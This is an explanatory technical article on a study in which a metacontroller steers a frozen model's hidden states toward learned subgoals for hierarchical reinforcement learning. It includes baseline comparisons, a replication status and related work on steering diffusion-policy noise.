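The researchers trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on the grid recordings, and an eight-layer state-space model, a recurrent architecture, on the ant's. Each hidden state has 256 numbers, and the transformer has only about three million parameters. The loss is

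L = Σ_t [ −ln p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) − λ · ln p(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t) ]

where o_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, and λ sets how much the next observation counts. Predicting observations turned out to help. Some grid models trained with a very low λ never formed subgoal representations that a controller could use, although the researchers suspect that this is peculiar to their environment.

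### Decoding the current subgoal

Linear probes on the transformer's early layers identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four. Accuracy jumped to about 50% around the middle of the network. Within an episode, the probability the probe assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the agent moved, as expected from the Bayesian argument.

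An accuracy of 50% could still be higher. An agent that has just stepped on colour 0 always goes to colour 1 next, so from then on the history determines the pair. This applies to roughly half of the steps, and in the other half the agent's direction and the training lists narrow down the options. Either the model didn't represent everything it could have inferred, or a linear probe couldn't read it. In models trained for longer, accuracy also fell again near the output.

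### One controller for each subgoal

The researchers then tested whether they could make the frozen model pursue a subgoal of their choice. For each subgoal g they trained a matrix U_g that changes the hidden state e at one layer:

e ← e + U_g · e

During this training, the true subgoal labels determined which matrix was active, and training adjusted the matrices to reduce the error in the predicted actions. At test time, the researchers activated the matrices by hand in the order of the new list, switching to the next one each time the agent reached a subgoal. The model completed the new lists at a high rate when the controllers were in the middle of the network, and did worse when they were closer to the input or the output.

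The test is slightly weaker than one with a fixed steering vector. U_g stays the same, but the added vector U_g·e depends on the hidden state, which also encodes the agent's position, so the controller could contribute to the route. Its contribution is probably small, because each matrix was limited to rank 16 in the grid, and finding a way around walls takes more than one linear step. Controllers also worked better on models with longer pretraining, which suggests that the pretrained layers do most of the navigation.

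Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the same directions. To test that, the researchers could have removed or swapped the subgoal that the probe reads and checked whether the unsteered model's behavior changed.

### A controller that finds the subgoals itself

The labelled controllers need someone to supply the subgoals and specify when to switch between them. The metacontroller learns these from unlabelled recordings. It is a second network with three parts, attached to the middle of the frozen model.

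1. **The encoder** proposes a code z̃_t of eight numbers at every step. It outputs a mean μ_t and a variance Σ_t, and draws the code from a normal distribution with those values.
2. **The switch** outputs a number β_t between 0 and 1, which decides how much of the proposal to accept.
3. **The decoder** turns the resulting code z_t into a matrix U_t, which changes the hidden state in the same way as a labelled controller.

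During this training, the encoder receives a summary of the whole recorded episode, including the steps after t. An agent's first few moves are often consistent with several destinations, but the full recording shows where it went. The switch receives only the current hidden state, a summary of earlier hidden states and the previous code, so it can also work when the future is unknown.

The switch combines the proposal with the previous code:

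z_t = β_t · z̃_t + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1}

The coefficient β_t plays roughly the role of an option's termination condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that a code is a single number, that the previous code is 0.8 and stands for "go to red", and that the encoder proposes −1.2, which stands for "go to blue". With β_t = 0.02, the new code is 0.02 × (−1.2) + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the agent keeps heading for red. With β_t = 0.98, it is −1.16, and the agent turns towards blue. With β_t = 0.5, it is −0.2, which may not stand for anything useful. Even at β_t = 0.02, only about 13% of the original code remains after 100 steps, so a subgoal that takes the ant 100 steps needs a β_t much closer to zero.

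The loss has one term for predicting actions and another that limits how much information the codes carry:

L = Σ_t [ −ln p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z_1, …, z_t) + α · KL( N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

Without the second term, the encoder could use its access to future steps to pass on every coming move. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about the episode. For each of the eight numbers, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A proposal with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to this term, while a more precise one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8.

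This term also discourages frequent changes of code, even though the loss contains no direct penalty for switching. When β_t is close to zero, the proposal barely affects the agent, so the encoder can propose a standard normal distribution, which adds nothing to the term. The encoder needs a precise proposal, which increases the term, only when the switch lets the proposal through. It can therefore improve the predictions with the smallest increase in the term by sending a few informative codes at the moments when the agent's behaviour changes.

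After training, β_t stayed near zero for most of an episode and jumped close to 1 when the agent changed subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call this division into subgoals "essentially perfect". They show three example episodes per environment but, unlike some work on dividing videos, don't report a score that counts missed and false switches.

### Why freezing the model mattered

The metacontroller might have imposed this division by itself, so the researchers repeated the training without freezing the base model, letting it adapt to the codes. They varied α, the weight of the information term, and compared the two systems on how well they predicted actions and how much information their codes used.

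With a frozen model, a small increase in information sharply improved prediction at the point where the switch's openings began to match the subgoal changes. The best solution therefore had matching openings over a wide range of α. When both networks trained together, no such range appeared, and for most values of α the switch opened once at the start of the episode and then stayed shut.

This is probably because one code per episode compresses the training data better. Identifying one of 16 lists takes four bits, whereas choosing three subgoals separately, each from four options, takes six. A base model that is still training can learn that a code means "first 0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3" and carry out the whole list. A frozen model can't learn new meanings, so the metacontroller has to use what the model already responds to, which seems to be the current subgoal. The single code also explains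 why the jointly trained system fails on the test list, which isn't one of the 16.

This is the study's strongest evidence that next-step training had already organised the model around subgoals, but it comes from a small sample. For this comparison, the researchers used one base model per environment, with ten training runs for each value of α, and judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals. Only the ant comparison isolates the effect of freezing, because joint training started from the pretrained weights there and from random weights in the grid.

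### Moving a code to a new situation

A code that stands for "go to blue" should work in any layout and at any moment. To test this on the ant, the researchers let the metacontroller draw codes at random, kept the ones that were active when the ant reached a given colour, and inserted them into episodes with other layouts.

With a "go to blue" code inserted at step 30, the ant reached its goal in 36% of episodes, up from 23%. In some of these episodes the ant turned around on its way to another colour, which the recorded experts rarely did. In a second test, the researchers activated the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a transition that never occurs in the training data. This raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

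The codes therefore carry over to new situations, but they failed in most attempts. The researchers note that they collected the codes through a noisy random process, so a code that was active when the ant reached blue could have been imprecise and led there by chance.

### Learning from rewards

The encoder can't choose codes for a new task, because it needs a recording of the whole episode. In internal reinforcement learning, a new policy takes its place. This policy is a small recurrent network that receives the hidden states so far and outputs a code. It is the only part that still learns. The frozen model, the switch and the decoder become part of the environment, which works as follows:

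1. The policy draws a code, such as one for "go to red".
2. The decoder turns the code into a matrix, and the frozen model chooses moves while that matrix changes its hidden states.
3. After each move, the switch computes β. While β stays below a fixed threshold, the code remains exactly the same.
4. When β reaches the threshold, the policy receives the current hidden state and draws the next code.

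On the grid's test list, the policy ideally makes six choices, one per subgoal, while the frozen model makes all the moves.

With the metacontroller, the policy has to choose only eight numbers each time the subgoal changes, whereas a policy that wrote directly into the residual stream would have to choose 256 at every step.

To update the policy, they compared each episode's reward R with the rest of its batch:

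A = (R − R̄) / (σ_R + δ)

Here R̄ and σ_R are the batch's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in an episode more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In a batch of 1,024 episodes with one success, the successful episode has an A of about 31, while each failure has an A of about −0.03. If every episode fails, A is zero for all of them, so the policy learns nothing. This method is close to GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, which compares several answers to the same question.

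### How fewer decisions make credit easier to assign

After a success, the learner has to work out which of its choices helped. In an appendix, Kobayashi and colleagues analyse a simple case in which one code lasts for a whole episode. The policy outputs a mean μ that depends on its weights φ, and the code is z = μ + ε, where ε is random noise.

One way to train this policy is to credit every single action a_t and work backwards through the frozen model to the code. If s_t is the history up to step t, the estimated direction of improvement after an episode with reward r is

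r · [ Σ_t ∂ ln π(a_t | s_t, z) / ∂z ] · ∂μ/∂φ

Internal reinforcement learning credits the code itself:

r · ε · ∂μ/∂φ

The first formula adds up a term for every action, and each action includes some randomness that didn't affect the outcome. The ant takes up to 500 steps with eight torques each, so an episode can contain 4,000 random numbers. The second formula contains only the eight random numbers in ε, however long the episode lasts. If episodes with a positive ε tend to succeed, training raises the policy's mean, and it needs fewer episodes to detect the pattern than with the first formula.

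The second method treats the frozen model as a black box, so it loses the first method's information about how the code affects each action. Its noise also grows with the size of the code. It should therefore do best when codes are small and last a long time. This result is derived under simplifying assumptions, and the experiments did not measure the noise.

### Results against the other methods

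The researchers ran each method 30 times in each environment. For methods with a metacontroller, they trained three metacontrollers on each of ten pretrained models. The methods included CompILE, the older segmenting method that Harvey and colleagues also tested.

| Method | Base model | How long one choice lasts | Result on the test list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Frozen | Until the switch opens | High success |
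| The same, with β fixed at 1 | Frozen | One step | Good start, then no learning |
| The same, after joint training | Trained with the metacontroller | Often the whole episode | Close to zero |
| CompILE | Trained with the segmenting network | One learned segment | Close to zero |
| GRPO-style training of the model's own actions | Fine-tuned | One step | Close to zero |

None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. For the ant, the researchers divided the success rate by the expert's. The expert completed the test list only 70% of the time, so a score of 1 means success in 70% of episodes.

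The GRPO-style method failed mainly because its starting success rate was so low. The pretrained model completed the test list about once in a million attempts, so a run of a million episodes would contain about one success. Choosing one action at a time only partly explains the low rate. The model had also learned from the recordings which subgoals follow which, and the test list requires transitions it had never seen. Internal reinforcement learning began with a large advantage because the penalty in the metacontroller's loss treats each new code as independent of the last. If the codes corresponded perfectly to the grid's four subgoals, random choices would complete the list about once in 4,096 attempts.

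Fixing β at 1 is similar to Liu and Jing's control, which forced every option to stop after one step. In their small grid, the options kept nearly all of their benefit. Here, the metacontroller without lasting codes also began with a fairly high success rate, so changing the hidden states helped exploration even when each change lasted only one step. But the policy couldn't build on its successes. This fits the argument about credit assignment, since a policy that chooses a new code at every step has far more choices to evaluate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers fixed β from the start of the metacontroller's training, so the codes themselves may have been worse as well as shorter.

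The comparison with CompILE has a similar complication. The researchers adapted it to their architecture and started it from the pretrained weights, but those weights continued to change, and its segmenting network worked from raw observations instead of hidden states. Either difference could explain its failure.

For every method, the researchers chose the settings, including α, that gave the best results on the test task itself. All the methods had this advantage, so the ranking is fair. But the number of switches depends on α, which the researchers selected partly using rewards from the new task. Using the method on a different problem might take several complete training runs to find an α that works.

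### Conditions that favoured the method

The environments suit the method unusually well. Every task is a list of subgoals from a set of four. The recorded agents practised all four, and any order is possible, so it does no harm to assume that the next subgoal doesn't depend on the last one. In cooking, where the order of the steps matters, the same assumption would waste many attempts. The end of each subgoal is also easy to detect, because the agent has just stepped on a certain colour. The researchers relied on this when they designed a switch that can't see the future. Detecting the end would be harder for a robot that has to decide whether a screw is tight enough.

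Each environment also had just one test list. The layout changed between episodes but the order of the colours didn't, so the policy only had to find one good sequence of codes by trial and error, rather than work out from an instruction which subgoals a new task requires.

The metacontroller also needed cleaner data than pretraining did. When the researchers replaced some of the experts' moves with random ones, the models still formed subgoal representations that labelled controllers could use, but the metacontroller became worse at compressing subgoals into codes as the noise increased. For the ant, they therefore trained the metacontroller on new recordings in which the expert always took its average action. This removed the random variation in the pretraining data, but internet text has no equivalent noise-free version.

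Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their results come from a controlled setting and name larger models and tasks as the next step. They are particularly interested in language models that reason, where a code might stand for a whole step of an argument. Experiments on backtracking suggest that a language model's hidden states may not be organised around such steps as neatly as the navigation models' are around colours, since the direction that Ward and colleagues found was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack.

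### Replication and related work on language models

Only part of the result has been independently confirmed so far. A developer known as lucidrains created a public reimplementation within days of the paper's release. Its project page, PyPI's *metacontroller-pytorch*, credits a contributor, Diego Calanzone, with replicating "interpretable temporal segmentation" on BabyAI, a different grid world. The page reports no success rates and no results from internal reinforcement learning, although the code includes that stage. Contributors also found several errors during the work. In one version, for example, the switch didn't receive the previous code. Ecosyste.ms's record of the project, *metacontroller*, shows that the page didn't yet mention the replication in early February 2026, so the contributors took more than a month to reach that point.

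No published work seems to have applied the full method to a large language model yet, but several projects from 2026 use parts of it. In *HiPER* (2026), a language-model agent keeps one subgoal over several turns and decides at each turn whether to replace it. Training divides credit among the decisions about whether to switch, which subgoal to choose and which action to take. This is the same structure as internal reinforcement learning, except that the model writes its subgoals and switches as text. People can therefore read them, and nobody has to discover a code, but the method can use only subgoals that the model can put into words.

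Other projects do apply reinforcement learning to hidden states. GRPO adjusts the probability of each choice, but a hidden state that the network computes deterministically has no probability to adjust. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) addresses this by passing gradients through the hidden computation. Its model learns to write one marker to continue its reasoning in hidden states and another to return to text. In the first training stage, these markers surround the parts of written reasoning where the next token was most uncertain, so a hidden stretch need not correspond to a subgoal.

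*Scaffolding Minds* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, instead adds random changes to the hidden states. The model draws each change from a distribution whose centre and spread depend on the input, so each change has a probability that training can raise or lower. The metacontroller solves the problem in the same way, by drawing its codes from a normal distribution. Neither project discovers subgoals in recorded behaviour, as internal reinforcement learning does.

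*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses a pretrained language model to suggest latent actions to a separate policy that is learning by reinforcement, rather than having a small policy steer a large frozen model. On two sets of simulated robot tasks, the suggestions raised average success by 12 to 13 percentage points, but only to 27.2% on CLEVR-Robot and 15.2% on Meta-World. Stronger language models gave better guidance.

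Adding a high-level policy to a finished model also has support outside this architecture. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started from agents pretrained without any hierarchy and trained only a high-level policy for another 500,000 steps, which consistently improved performance. These agents are designed to take a description of a goal as input, so the high-level policy could set subgoals through that input and didn't have to find a way to set them among the hidden states.

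### Choosing a diffusion policy's noise

Six months earlier, robotics researchers had treated a frozen model as part of the environment. Many robot policies are diffusion models, which refine random noise into a block of movements. If the refinement adds no further randomness, the noise w and the robot's state s together determine the action, a = π(s, w). An ordinary diffusion policy draws w from a standard normal distribution. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues instead trained a small policy to choose w, a method they call DSRL.

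Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to pass an obstacle on either side, and the left side turns out to be blocked more often. Some noise vectors lead to the left and others to the right. DSRL learns to choose the second kind, while the diffusion policy's weights stay the same. *OGPO* (2026) writes the new environment as

P_W(s′ | s, w) = P(s′ | s, π(s, w))

where P gives the probability of the next state s′. From the small policy's point of view, choosing w is the action, and almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. It never has to compute gradients through the large diffusion model, which makes training cheaper.

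Internal reinforcement learning has the same structure, with codes in place of noise, but it must first learn a metacontroller. DSRL needs no equivalent because a diffusion policy already has an input that selects among behaviours. However, DSRL has to use that noise input as it is, and two different noise vectors can produce nearly the same movement. A learner that evaluates noise directly would have to discover the value of each vector separately. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), which applies DSRL to robots moving among people, explains that the method avoids this by first learning the value of actions. The method can then estimate the value of a noise vector that the robot has never tried by computing which action it leads to.

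Choosing the noise is harder for large robot policies because they need more of it. A policy that predicts 50 actions of seven numbers each starts from 350 random numbers. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails when researchers apply it directly to noise of this size. They therefore have DSRL choose the noise for one action and repeat that noise 50 times. The noise then doesn't vary across the 50 actions, and the diffusion model receives a kind of input it never received in training. The metacontroller avoids a comparable problem by learning a code of eight numbers, but only after a separate stage of training on clean recordings.

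The paper also criticises DSRL for requiring an extra policy, two to ten networks that estimate values, and careful tuning. It proposes searching for a single noise vector, a "golden ticket", that improves the policy when the robot uses it in every situation.

*OGPO* mainly proposes fine-tuning the entire diffusion policy, which gives up the protection of a frozen model but lets the robot learn movements that no choice of noise would produce. For comparison, it also tests a stronger version of DSRL that generates several noise vectors, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and adds some imitation of past successes.

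These methods also differ in how long one choice lasts. A golden ticket stays the same for the whole task. DSRL chooses new noise for each block of actions, and engineers fix the block length in advance. The metacontroller keeps each code until a learned switch detects that the agent has reached its subgoal.
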